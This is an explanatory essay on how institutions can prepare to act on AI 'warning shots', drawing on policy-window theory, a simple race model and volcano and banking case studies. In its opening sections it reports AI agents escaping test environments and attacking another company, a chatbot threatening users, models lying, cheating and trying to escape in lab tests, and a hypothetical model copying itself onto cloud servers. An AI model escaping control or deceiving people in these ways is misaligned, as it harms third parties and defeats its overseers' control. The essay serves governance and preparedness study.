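# Readiness for AI warning shots: what institutions need in place before an incident

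## What a warning shot is, and why it can be wasted

In AI safety and governance, a warning shot is an incident with limited harm that reveals a larger danger early enough for a response to reduce it. The phrase comes from soldiers firing near an approaching vehicle to make it stop. A typical example is an AI system that escapes a test environment and does little damage, because the same failure in a more capable system could be disastrous. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

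AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the term a broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and a narrow sense, which requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. An AI system's attempt to break out of its safeguards would count only in the broad sense if someone caught it before it did any harm. For anyone planning a response, timing matters more than the size of the harm, because an event is a warning only if people still have time to act on it.

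*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that many researchers expect strict and costly rules to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. But an incident brings only attention. Institutions still have to draft the law, train the team and give an official the power to issue orders, and they can rarely do all of that in the weeks when attention is high.

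NASA put a warning to use after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed all three crew members during a launch simulation in January 1967. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that the engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced it to worn wiring beside a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies could do the same today. When a model misbehaves, they write, its developer cannot find the faulty part and instead retrains the model until the behavior becomes rare.

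### What an institution needs beforehand

Readiness is what an institution has in place, before an incident, that lets it notice, decide and act in time. It consists of prepared options, response capacity and thresholds, but these are of little use unless someone has the authority to decide. NASA's engineers had much of this readiness in 1967.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. This would be a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control. They argue that even without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop it.

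A prepared option is a response that someone worked out before the incident, with its legal basis, cost and steps written down. Here it might be a draft order for cloud companies to suspend the accounts running the copy, with the relevant statute cited and the compensation for other customers already calculated.

Response capacity means the trained people, tools, money and contacts needed to respond at once. For the escaped model, that is an on-call team that knows how to find the copy and has after-hours phone numbers for the cloud companies' security staff. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish this from what they call a capability, a function that a government must be able to perform, such as shutting down a data center. A government can list that function without employing anyone who could perform it.

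A threshold is a condition, agreed in advance, that triggers a named action. For example, a rule might say that the suspension order goes out if a copy of the model has run outside the developer's control for one hour. Several AI developers have voluntarily adopted rules of this type, known as if-then commitments, under which the company applies specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. California, New York and Illinois have put a threshold into law by requiring large developers to report a "critical safety incident", although it triggers a report rather than a response.

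Decision authority is the legal power to order a response, held by a named person or body. In the example, it belongs to the official whose signature makes the draft order binding. If two ministries each believe the other has the power to sign, the draft is of little use.

However a threshold is drafted, lowering it produces more false alarms, where an institution acts and no disaster follows, and raising it produces more misses, where the institution fails to act and a disaster does follow. Mengesha points out that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while misses let harm build up unseen. An exercise, which is a rehearsal of an invented incident at a table or in the field, is a relatively cheap way to find such problems early.

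### Policy windows and the three streams

The standard account of why some crises lead to new policy and others do not comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who set it out in 1984 after studying the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), a review of the literature that followed, describes noticing a problem, devising solutions and choosing one as three separate streams that can run in any order. Kingdon rejected the view that officials, civil servants and ministers complete these steps in sequence.

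The problem stream consists of the issues that policymakers are paying attention to. Their attention shifts abruptly, often after a sudden event, and does not reliably track how serious a problem is. In the policy stream, researchers, officials and interest groups develop proposals. This work is slow because a usable proposal must be technically feasible, acceptable to specialists and the public, tolerable in cost, and likely to be well received by elected politicians. The politics stream covers the public mood, elections, organized interests and the beliefs of whoever holds office.

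When the three come together, a policy window opens, a short period after an event in which governments can adopt measures that were politically impossible before. Governments usually don't adopt any such measures before the window closes.

An incident mostly affects the problem stream. It may also shift the public mood, but the policy stream contains only what people put there earlier. Suppose an AI incident fills the news and a legislature wants to act within the month. If a costed bill exists, and the agencies and companies concerned have already raised their objections to it, the legislature can debate that bill. If none exists, staff must first work out what current law permits, then consult, draft, discover the objections and redraft. By then another subject has taken over the news. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution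 already exists. If so, having no solution ready would also shorten the window for acting.

Having too many proposals can have the same effect as having none. *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library summary for campaigners, lists the failure of any single alternative to emerge as one reason that windows close. If five agencies each produce a rival draft, the available weeks can run out before one is chosen.

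The response to an incident also depends on how people define the problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as explaining how policy is made under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, people might see it as a security lapse, carelessness by one firm, or evidence that developers cannot control what they build. Each interpretation favors different solutions, and one that already has a finished proposal has an advantage.

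*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, reviews later work that qualifies the theory. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that dramatic events do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether organized groups are ready to mobilize and whether the event's causes and harms are clear. In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues divided the window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, which determines whether the proposal becomes policy. Veto powers and party numbers matter in the decision window, so a well-drafted proposal can still fail there.

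Something like this seems to have happened with laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, where a policy proposal was ready but politics blocked it. Biosecurity experts had worried about this research for years before COVID-19, and the proposal to ban the riskiest work was simple and, in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, cheap. The pandemic then drew the world's attention to the subject. Yet *If Anyone Builds It* reports that, as of August 2025, the research continued largely unrestricted around the world and the issue had become more politicized than before.

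Statistical evidence also counts against the idea that disasters bring reform by themselves. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of floods, storms and similar events in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011, and the deaths, economic losses and people affected, with each country's progress on disaster policy by 2011–2015. Progress was measured by scores from 1 to 5 on 22 activities under a United Nations framework. Countries that had suffered unusually badly did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and type of hazard. Governments scored themselves, and floods differ from AI incidents, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, countries with similar disasters differed a good deal in how much their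 policies moved, which suggests that conditions before the event may matter, though the study did not test which ones.

For AI there is a further difficulty, because the companies closest to the danger are competing with one another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a model of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the model a warning shot alone changes little. A simplified version shows why. Let the winner of the race gain V and the loser nothing, and let a disaster cost both sides D, whoever causes it. A lab believes that its own system would be safe with probability p, and its rival's with probability q. Then

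value of leading = pV − (1 − p)D

value of following = −(1 − q)D

and the advantage of leading is pV + (p − q)D. If the lab thinks both systems equally safe, p equals q and D drops out. A frightening incident may raise everyone's estimate of D, and the incentive to race stays where it was. If the lab thinks itself the more careful of the two, p is greater than q, and a higher D makes racing more attractive. The incident helps only if it is severe enough to make governments or the labs change the payoffs, for example through liability rules. In this simplified form the labs have no way to stop together, and that is the sort of choice an outside authority with a prepared option could add.

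### Which incidents would work

In 2026, researchers affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that calls for halting the development of more capable general AI, proposed eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot would succeed. A warning shot succeeds, in their sense, if it leads to effective action against the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

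The incident must be likely, since an event that never occurs can't motivate anyone. It must be timely, coming while a preventive response is still possible. It should be visceral enough to make an impression and sudden enough that people experience it as a single event, because they adjust to dangers that grow gradually. It should be unexpected, or observers will have no reason to revise their beliefs. People have to attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. It has to produce backlash against continued AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. And a response has to be available, which requires a well-developed and legitimate policy with well-placed advocates.

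The researchers then graded several imagined incidents as pass, uncertain or fail on each criterion. A pandemic that someone started with AI help would be visceral and sudden but hard to attribute to AI, because the pathogen might bear no trace of AI design and the AI developer might have kept no record of the conversations that led to it. Backlash would also be weak, since AI would probably help to find the treatment. A cyberattack on power or fuel supplies would be visceral for everyone affected, but the public has heard about such attacks for years, and the natural reaction is to buy AI tools for defense. Military uses score poorly because they arrive gradually, partly in secret, and look like an advantage to whoever has them. The researchers concluded that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will generate an appropriate response.

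They left the eighth criterion, an available response, out of this grading because it depends little on which incident occurs. That is reasonable when comparing incidents, but it means that their pessimism is based on features of events, which institutions mostly cannot choose, and leaves out the criterion institutions can influence most. Institutions can also influence some of the other criteria. For example, a rule requiring developers to keep records of suspicious use would make attribution easier.

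The backlash criterion depends on the goal. Someone who wants a halt to frontier AI would consider an incident a failure if it led only to better defenses. But an agency that wants stronger containment of test systems or faster incident reports could make good use of an incident even if it turned nobody against AI.

### A time budget

An available response must also arrive in time. Suppose a first incident does limited harm, and a much worse one of the same kind follows 90 days later. A countermeasure helps only if the institution detects the problem, decides what to do and deploys the countermeasure within those 90 days.

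| Stage | Prepared institution | Unprepared institution |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: learn what happened and what larger danger it points to | 5 days | 25 days |
| Decision: choose a measure and have someone with authority order it | 10 days | 60 days |
| Deployment: put the measure into effect | 30 days | 80 days |
| Total | 45 days | 165 days |
| Compared with the 90 days available | 45 days to spare | 75 days late |

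The prepared institution detects the danger sooner because companies already report to it and its analysts know what to look for. It decides sooner because it has already drafted its options, set the threshold that would justify using them, and settled who signs. It still needs 30 days to deploy its response, since inspections and technical changes take time even for a trained team. The unprepared institution spends most of its 60 decision days drafting options and finding out whether it has the legal power to act. It then has to hire people and sign contracts.

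The unprepared institution would still respond too late if it improved only one stage. Matching the prepared institution in detection alone would cut its total to 145 days, and matching it in either decision or deployment alone would cut it to 115. Improving detection and one of the other two would bring the total to 95 days, which is still five days over the limit. To finish in time, it has to improve both decision and deployment, which brings the total to 65 days. Other figures would give another ranking, and a real institution could save time by overlapping the stages, for instance by hiring before the decision is final. But the response depends on the total time, so a government that spends everything on monitoring may still respond late even if it learns of the danger early.

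Nobody knows the length of the interval in advance. If the incidents were 30 days apart, even the prepared institution would be too late with its full measure. It would need a smaller one, such as a temporary suspension, that it could impose within a week or two. Short intervals do occur. About two months after the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment again, and the company's security upgrades in between had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Halting an incident already under way needs a separate time limit, measured in hours, as *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) illustrates.

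In early work, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against scenarios from four classes of severe AI threat, partly on whether a government could use each capability within the scenario's timescale. In the vast majority of cases, it could not do so without specific preparation. Existing institutions seemed better placed for AI-assisted biological and cyber threats than for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap would defeat the whole response. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describes the results as illustrative, so they indicate a direction but not reliable magnitudes.

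### Whether to rely on a warning shot at all

One objection to the whole approach is that a clear incident may never come. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern argues that the idea is confused because a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happened, so anyone who doubts the danger can always see the incident as a minor bug that engineers have since fixed. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users. Sydney obviously could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny. Microsoft adjusted the system, and the public got used to it. Gwern compares this to the normalization of deviance, a pattern in many industrial accidents in which small failures cause no harm, people have reasons to ignore them, and everyone concludes that the danger was exaggerated.

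This is a strong argument against waiting to be convinced, but a weaker one against thresholds. If an agency writes down in advance that an AI system's escape from a test environment triggers an outside investigation, it needs to establish only that the escape took place, without agreeing on what it means. People can then argue about interpretation before they have a particular incident to explain away. The remedy is incomplete, since nobody can list every kind of event beforehand, and disagreement over whether a system has crossed a threshold can block action. Someone therefore also needs the authority to act on an ambiguous event that fits no rule.

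Yudkowsky and Soares have a different reason to doubt that a clear warning will come. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could defeat, so any disaster that humanity survives will come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then say that the true problem was misuse, or that the model was not intelligent enough, and continue. They also note that researchers have already caught AI models lying, cheating and trying to escape in laboratory tests, and that the world barely reacted. In an older forum discussion, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one contributor is more hopeful and expects AI systems to embezzle, threaten and desert on a scale that will make the problem clear to most people. The record up to 2025 fits Yudkowsky and Soares better, although it consists largely of laboratory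 findings that few people outside the field saw.

Preparation can still be useful if no incident comes. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the ability to mobilize institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy a government might choose, because they help in many scenarios. Specialized measures are a riskier investment because they cost money to maintain and may fit the wrong incident.

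The other main worry is that planning for a warning shot becomes an excuse to wait for one. *Warning shots*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, says that many people openly hope for a disaster that will make governments take the danger seriously. It argues that this hope is grim and unnecessary, because concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026 without a catastrophe, and governments grasped the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. In other fields, the post argues, politicians could wait for a disaster because their own lives were seldom at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone. A commenter replied that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only when something visceral happens, though a vivid fictional scenario might have the same effect as a real disaster.

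Neither side of that exchange gives a reason not to prepare. Mengesha wants far more effort on crisis response but still considers prevention the better investment against existential risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares want preparation to start now because they oppose waiting for an incident. The worry applies to particular measures. Some, such as an emergency shutdown of data centers, are justified only if an incident shows that the danger is greater than it now appears, and it makes sense to draft these and hold them back. Others, such as better isolation of test environments, may be justified on present evidence. Delaying those until after the next incident means accepting the risk until then, and officials who choose to do so should have to give their reasons.

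## Two volcanoes: Nevado del Ruiz in 1985 and Pinatubo in 1991

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes, and Pinatubo is on the Philippine island of Luzon. At both, small explosions came about two months before the main eruption, so the authorities had roughly the same time to act on them. The explosion at Ruiz on September 11, 1985 came 63 days before the eruption of November 13, which sent a mudflow over the town of Armero. Pinatubo's first steam explosions were on April 2, 1991, and its main eruption followed 74 days later, on June 15.

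The Ruiz eruption was fairly small, yet it killed more than 23,000 people, according to *Lessons from 40 years of communicating volcanic risk during crises* (Mani, Barclay and colleagues, 2025). The Pinatubo eruption was one of the largest of the twentieth century and killed between 200 and 300 people. That death toll comes from *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and other Filipino and American scientists who issued the warnings.

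### Ruiz: from the first earthquakes to November 13

Armero was in danger because an eruption of Nevado del Ruiz could melt part of the volcano's ice cap. The meltwater would then pick up soil and rock in the river canyons and become a lahar, a fast volcanic mudflow. According to the National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a lahar in 1845 killed 1,000 people and crossed the ground where Armero later stood. Nobody living in 1985 had seen one. The Colombian Civil Defense published a booklet that year on about a dozen hazards, but it left out volcanoes.

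Climbers began to report earthquakes and gas plumes on Nevado del Ruiz in December 1984. In March 1985 John Tomblin, a United Nations scientist, inspected the mountain and recommended seismographs, a map of the areas at risk and an evacuation plan. A volcanologist recalled in Eos, an earth science magazine, that Colombia had no institution in charge of volcanoes at the time. INGEOMINAS, the national institute of geology and mines, took on the job, and the first four portable seismographs reached the mountain in July.

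The explosion of September 11 lasted at least six hours. It set off an avalanche of snow, ice and debris that ran 27 km down the Azufrado River valley and stopped high on the mountain without hurting anyone. Two months later a much larger flow came down the same valley, merged with one from the Lagunillas River and destroyed Armero. The September explosion therefore closely fits the definition of a warning shot.

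Officials did respond to it. The director of Civil Defense drew up an emergency plan that month. On October 7 INGEOMINAS finished a hazard map that showed Armero completely inundated, and the accompanying report put the chance of catastrophic lahars at 100 percent if Ruiz erupted. Civil Defense bought radios, gas masks and body bags and counted the people living along five rivers. On October 29 the emergency committee of Tolima, Armero's department, reviewed the map, a set of probability estimates and a worst-case scenario. Continuous tremor began under the volcano on November 10. Two days later geologists climbed to the summit to sample gas and saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion.

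The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) reconstructs the last day from interviews and written accounts, which disagree on some details. A steam explosion began at 3:05 p.m., and ash was falling on Armero within about two hours. The regional director of Civil Defense in Ibagué, the departmental capital, heard of the explosion within an hour or so, and his counterpart at INGEOMINAS advised him to prepare for evacuation. At 5:00 the Tolima committee held a long-scheduled meeting. Members named Armero among the towns that should get ready, asked the police to alert their stations, and discussed the agenda for a larger planning meeting two days later. In Armero, a priest reassured people at the 6:00 mass, and radio announcers reportedly told them to stay calm and indoors. At about 7:30 the Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly radioed its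 Armero office to order an evacuation.

The main eruption started at 9:09 p.m. At about 9:45 the regional Civil Defense director tried to radio an evacuation order to Armero but could not get through. Around 10:30 he overheard people in other towns warning Armero that an "avalanche" was coming. Water reached the town at about 11:00. Waves of warm mud followed a few minutes later and were up to 6 m deep at the hospital.

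### What Armero lacked

Several people tried to start an evacuation that day, but none of them could complete it alone. INGEOMINAS could recommend one, the Tolima committee could ask for preparations, and the national head of Civil Defense, reached in the afternoon, told his regional director to alert the stations in northern Tolima. But local officials in Armero had to carry out any order from Ibagué, and the National Research Council concluded that they never recognized the risk to the town. When the mud swept the mayor away, he was reportedly saying over a ham radio that he did not think there was much danger.

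Nobody had settled in advance what evidence would be enough to act on, so officials in Ibagué had to reconsider with each new report. They had ash, an explosion resembling September's and three days of tremor, but during their meeting they also heard by radio that conditions in northern Tolima had returned to normal. Scientists collected the seismograph records of the tremor that accompanied the eruption only the next day, too late to use them. The National Research Council doubts that people would have left home in darkness and rain before anyone had seen a mudflow. But officials may have had up to an hour and three-quarters after the eruption began to sound a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour.

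A cruder trigger would have given Armero much more time. If the plan had sent residents to high ground for one night after any steam explosion at the summit, they would have had nearly eight hours' notice on November 13. They would also have evacuated unnecessarily on September 11 and again in late October, after another small explosion. Such a rule is easy to write in hindsight, and the authorities were hoping to avoid false alarms like these.

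The warning route from Ibagué to households in Armero was also incomplete. It ran by radio to a few local offices, during a storm that kept cutting the power. The planning meeting on November 15 was supposed to settle how those offices would alert the public and what instructions they would give. The wording of the warnings also mattered. When the mayor heard that mud was coming, he apparently pictured something slow that would leave plenty of time, while others expected more ash or a flood like a recent minor one. Some families escaped because friends or relatives telephoned them, probably from Líbano, a town upstream where people could hear the flow.

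These gaps came from a reluctance to risk being wrong. The American volcanologist Barry Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concluded that the government had on the whole acted responsibly but would not bear the economic or political costs of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Scientists had foreseen the hazard accurately but could not predict its timing precisely, so waiting for certainty meant gambling on a last-minute warning. Voight calls the outcome "a calculated risk" and attributes it to "cumulative human error", including a year of delays in emergency planning. The Colombian Congress had criticized INGEOMINAS and Civil Defense for publicity that it said might scare people, but the National Research Council looked for such fear and found none.

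Attitudes changed within days. The Los Angeles Times' *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption* reported that on November 16 the communications minister mistakenly announced on national radio and television that Ruiz had erupted again and warned people along the rivers.

### Pinatubo: building a warning system in ten weeks

Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years, and scientists misread its earliest signs. In August 1990, after a large earthquake on Luzon, villagers from the Aetas, the mountain's indigenous people, reported rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide. Sister Emma Fondevilla relayed their report. A team from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) told the provincial governor that volcanic activity was not the cause. Fondevilla came back on April 3, 1991, the day after steam explosions on the mountain.

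This time PHIVOLCS installed a seismograph, which recorded about 500 earthquakes. The scientists could not tell whether rising magma or hot groundwater was causing them, but they recommended evacuating every village within 10 km of the summit, and about 5,000 Aetas moved into camps. Colombian officials took no comparable step while the evidence was ambiguous.

PHIVOLCS had most of its portable instruments at Taal, another restless volcano, so it asked for American help. The US Geological Survey (USGS) had run a mobile response team since 1986, as its *Mobile Response Team Saves Lives in Volcano Crises* (1997) describes. Although the team already owned equipment bought for emergencies, it needed two weeks to assess the danger, pack, postpone other work and obtain funding. Three scientists arrived on April 23. By May 7 radio-linked seismometers were locating earthquakes almost as they happened.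 On May 13 the scientists measured Pinatubo emitting about 500 metric tons of sulfur dioxide a day, a sign of magma.

On May 19, a colleague overseas who had seen only the earthquake records advised that the swarm was "not very dangerous". The team set the advice aside because gas emissions were high and rising. Punongbayan and colleagues believe the advice alone could have been disastrous, since Filipinos often defer to foreign experts.

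The scientists also mapped the deposits of past eruptions, with only an hour or two a day for fieldwork, and combined them into a single worst-case map, which they released on May 23. By then they had shown a probability tree of possible outcomes to the national civil defense chief and the commanders of Clark, a US air base at the edge of the danger zone. They admitted its numbers were subjective. President Corazon Aquino and her cabinet received the map, and scientists briefed provincial governors, mayors and village leaders.

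Many of these officials had not known that Pinatubo was a volcano. They were slowly persuaded by a video of lahars, ash falls and pyroclastic flows, which are avalanches of hot ash and gas. The French volcanologist Maurice Krafft had made the video in response to Armero. The scientists handed out about 50 copies but largely kept it off television because they feared overstating the danger. They later regretted that decision.

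### Alert levels tied to actions

PHIVOLCS introduced a five-level alert scheme on May 13. The scientists described increasing unrest in steps that civil defense officials and military commanders could plan around. They did not promise a prediction, because they had no record of what had preceded earlier eruptions at Pinatubo. The levels were meant to trigger preparations and evacuations, unlike the reporting thresholds in AI law.

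| Level | Required signs | Stated meaning | Declared | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent | Not used before the eruption | None specified |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption | May 13 | 10 km, as recommended in April |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within 2 weeks | June 5 | 10 km; about 10,000 Aetas moved to camps |
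| 4 | Intense unrest, such as continuous tremor | Eruption possible within 24 hours | June 7 | 20 km on the west side, by order of Zambales province |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | June 9 | 20 km on all sides, then 30 km on June 14 and 40 km on June 15 |

Only the director of PHIVOLCS could set the alert level, although scientists worked on both sides of the volcano and in the capital region. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues found in *People's Response to Eruption Warning* that local governments and disaster councils ordered evacuations soon after PHIVOLCS declared each danger zone. Officials often missed the details of the levels, but they understood that each step up was more serious. The scheme also required the alert to stay at level 4 for another week after activity fell, or at level 3 for another 72 hours, because a volcano can go quiet just before it erupts.

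The press read the time windows in the alert levels as forecasts. By "possible within 2 weeks," scientists meant that they could no longer rule out an eruption in that period. When 24 hours passed at level 4 without an explosion, reporters complained that the prediction was wrong. PHIVOLCS then raised the alert to level 5 on June 9 because observers mistook a low cloud of ash for a pyroclastic flow. The mistake helped, because it persuaded more people to leave. On June 10 the US Air Force moved 14,500 people out of Clark, and the mayor of neighboring Angeles City accused the Americans of overreacting. Large explosions began on June 12.

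Alert levels and evacuation distances were less closely tied than the table suggests. PHIVOLCS had reached its highest level six days before the climax, so it had to announce the last two distances separately, the final one at 8:00 p.m. on June 15, at the height of the eruption. It also drew the zones as circles instead of following its own hazard map. A regional civil defense director had explained that people would most easily understand a zone drawn with a pencil on a string. PHIVOLCS could enlarge the circles quickly, but some people were moved out of safe places, which left too little transport for others who were in real danger.

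Punongbayan and colleagues describe the preparations as "barely one step ahead of Pinatubo". Officials had scheduled a test of the warning network for June 5, moved it to June 8 and never held it. Tayag and colleagues later surveyed 234 people and found that 29 percent had learned of the danger only by seeing the explosions of June 12. The scientists had treated ash as mainly a nuisance. A typhoon soaked the ash on the day of the main eruption, and roofs collapsing under the wet ash killed about 180 people, well over half of the dead.

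### What the response cost and saved

The USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) puts the scientists' spending during the crisis at less than $1.5 million. Governments and charities spent about $40 million on moving, housing and feeding people. Earlier research and equipment cost roughly $15 million, bringing the total to about $56 million.

Against this, the fact sheet estimates that at least $250 million in property was saved, mostly aircraft and other equipment at the US bases. It calls this at least five times the investment, but $250 million is about 4.5 times $56 million. Its separate estimates for the bases and the airlines total between $250 million and $375 million, so the ratio could be five, but that is not the minimum. The estimate of lives saved also ranges widely, from 5,000 to 20,000, while Punongbayan and colleagues write of more than 20,000 people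 who escaped certain death. The USGS acknowledges that some villagers might have left even without a warning because the explosions and earthquakes had frightened them.

These sums are for an evacuation that turned out to be necessary, but officials had to order it before they knew it would be. How likely must an eruption be before evacuation is worth its cost?

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the eruption comes and nobody has acted, and e the share of that loss that action prevents. Let p be the probability that the eruption comes while the action lasts. Then

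expected cost of acting = C + p(1 − e)L

expected cost of waiting = pL

Acting is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL. Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides leaves C < peL, and so the rule is to act when

p > C/(eL)

At Pinatubo, C was about $40 million. The $250 million in saved property already measures prevented loss, so it can stand for eL. Counting only property, evacuation was worthwhile at any probability above 40/250, or 16 percent. According to the USGS, other cost-benefit studies have valued a life at between $100,000 and $1 million. Including 5,000 lives at the lower value raises eL to $750 million and reduces the threshold to about 5 percent. At the higher value, the threshold falls below 1 percent.

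A threshold that low produces mostly false alarms, even when everyone applies it correctly. If 20 volcanic crises each had a 10 percent chance of an eruption, then with the Pinatubo figures and the lower value of life, evacuating every time would cost 20 × $40 million, or $800 million. On average, two of the volcanoes would erupt, and the evacuations would prevent $1.5 billion in losses. The policy would save a net $700 million, even though 18 of the 20 evacuations would look like mistakes because no eruption followed.

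Officials may reasonably worry that the public will stop listening. If repeated alarms halve the share of people who leave, e falls by half and the threshold doubles. Officials may also count a false alarm as a separate harm to themselves or their agency. If F is the size of that harm, the condition becomes

p > (C + F)/(eL + F)

With F at $200 million, the Pinatubo threshold rises from 5 to 25 percent. This is one way to express Voight's diagnosis of Ruiz, that a government that fears false alarms enough will wait for evidence that may not arrive in time.

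The right size for F is uncertain. PHIVOLCS kept Pinatubo at level 5 for months in 1992 while a lava dome grew out of sight in the crater, and Punongbayan and colleagues think it probably lost some credibility as a result. In December PHIVOLCS revised the scheme, reserving level 5 for large explosions and replacing "24 hours" with "hours to days". However, Punongbayan and colleagues concluded that in 1991 they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up evacuation plans.

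Armero shows how much the length of an evacuation matters. INGEOMINAS had pointed out that earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25 percent of the time. If that meant a 25 percent chance of a large eruption, spread evenly over a year, the chance was about 2 percent a month. Moving the town's roughly 27,000 people at Pinatubo's rate of about $670 each would have cost $18 million, which we assume covers one month. If evacuation saved 80 percent of the 22,000 lives at stake, each valued at $100,000, the monthly threshold would be 18/1,760, or about 1 percent. The rule therefore favors moving the whole town out, but for up to a year, with a 75 percent chance that no large eruption would come. It is understandable that no government wanted to order that.

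Evacuating the town to the hills for one night would have cost only about $540,000, at an assumed $20 a person, which puts the threshold near 1 in 3,000. The steam explosion on the afternoon of November 13 surely put the probability above that. But a one-night evacuation works only if people know the signal, the route and the reason beforehand. This preparation reduces C because people can leave later and return sooner, and it increases e because more of them go. Both changes lower the probability at which acting makes sense, so a prepared town can justify acting on weaker evidence.

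### Where the comparison is unfair

The scientists at Pinatubo had better equipment and support. Their seismometers sent data by radio to a base with computers, helicopters and telephones, and a trained foreign team could join them within weeks. The team at Ruiz started with four portable instruments, and Colombia had no volcano service. This difference was partly a matter of readiness, but nobody in Tolima could have removed it in the nine weeks after September 11, 1985.

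The volcanoes also behaved differently. Activity at Ruiz rose and fell for months, while unrest at Pinatubo increased steadily in the last two weeks before the eruption, a pace that the USGS geologist Richard Hoblitt called "just about right for people to react to it" in Live Science's *Pinatubo*. If Pinatubo had exploded in mid-May, before the hazard map existed, the Philippine response might look much less impressive.

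Terrain made the two evacuation problems different. The people in greatest danger at Pinatubo lived on or near the volcano, so a circular evacuation zone around the summit covered them. Armero was 45 km from the summit of Ruiz, outside even the widest circle used at Pinatubo. The danger to Armero followed a river, and officials had to persuade people who could hardly imagine that an eruption on a distant mountain would reach them. Armero would have been easier to evacuate in one respect, because safety was a short walk away, while Pinatubo's evacuees needed transport and camps.

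Most importantly, the two cases are not independent, because the scientists at Pinatubo knew what had happened at Armero and, in their own words, "were determined that such a tragedy would not be repeated". One reason they showed people video footage was that Armero's survivors had misunderstood mudflows. Some of the difference in deaths therefore reflects what volcanologists learned from Ruiz.

Ruiz's next eruption, in 1989, is a closer comparison because the mountain and the country were the same. By then Colombia had new monitoring stations and a geological service that issued daily updates. The service told residents that an eruption was imminent and that they needed to evacuate, and nobody died, according to Eos, which describes the eruption as similar to that of 1985. However, Armero no longer existed, and everyone downstream now knew what a lahar could do.

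## Bank failures of 2007 and 2008: plans on the shelf and powers that were missing

Colombian and Philippine officials could order an evacuation without a new law, but finance ministries in the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008 often lacked the equivalent power. The US Treasury had a list of emergency measures by April 2008, five months before it needed them, but only Congress could authorize them. British officials rehearsed trouble at a large bank in 2004 and concluded the next year that the law gave them no good way to handle a bank that failed. The law still had not changed when Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, ran short of money in September 2007.

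A bank can get into trouble in two ways. It may run out of cash because depositors and lenders all want their money back at once, even though its loans are worth more than it owes. A central bank can solve that problem by lending to it. Or losses may use up the bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. More lending does not fix that, so someone has to put in new capital or close the bank.

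### Bear Stearns and the Break the Glass memo

The American warning was the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns over the weekend of March 14, 2008. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, financed J. P. Morgan's purchase of Bear Stearns and in effect took on the risk of losses on $29 billion of Bear Stearns's assets. Shareholders eventually received $10 a share, up from a first offer of $2, and Bear Stearns's lenders lost nothing.

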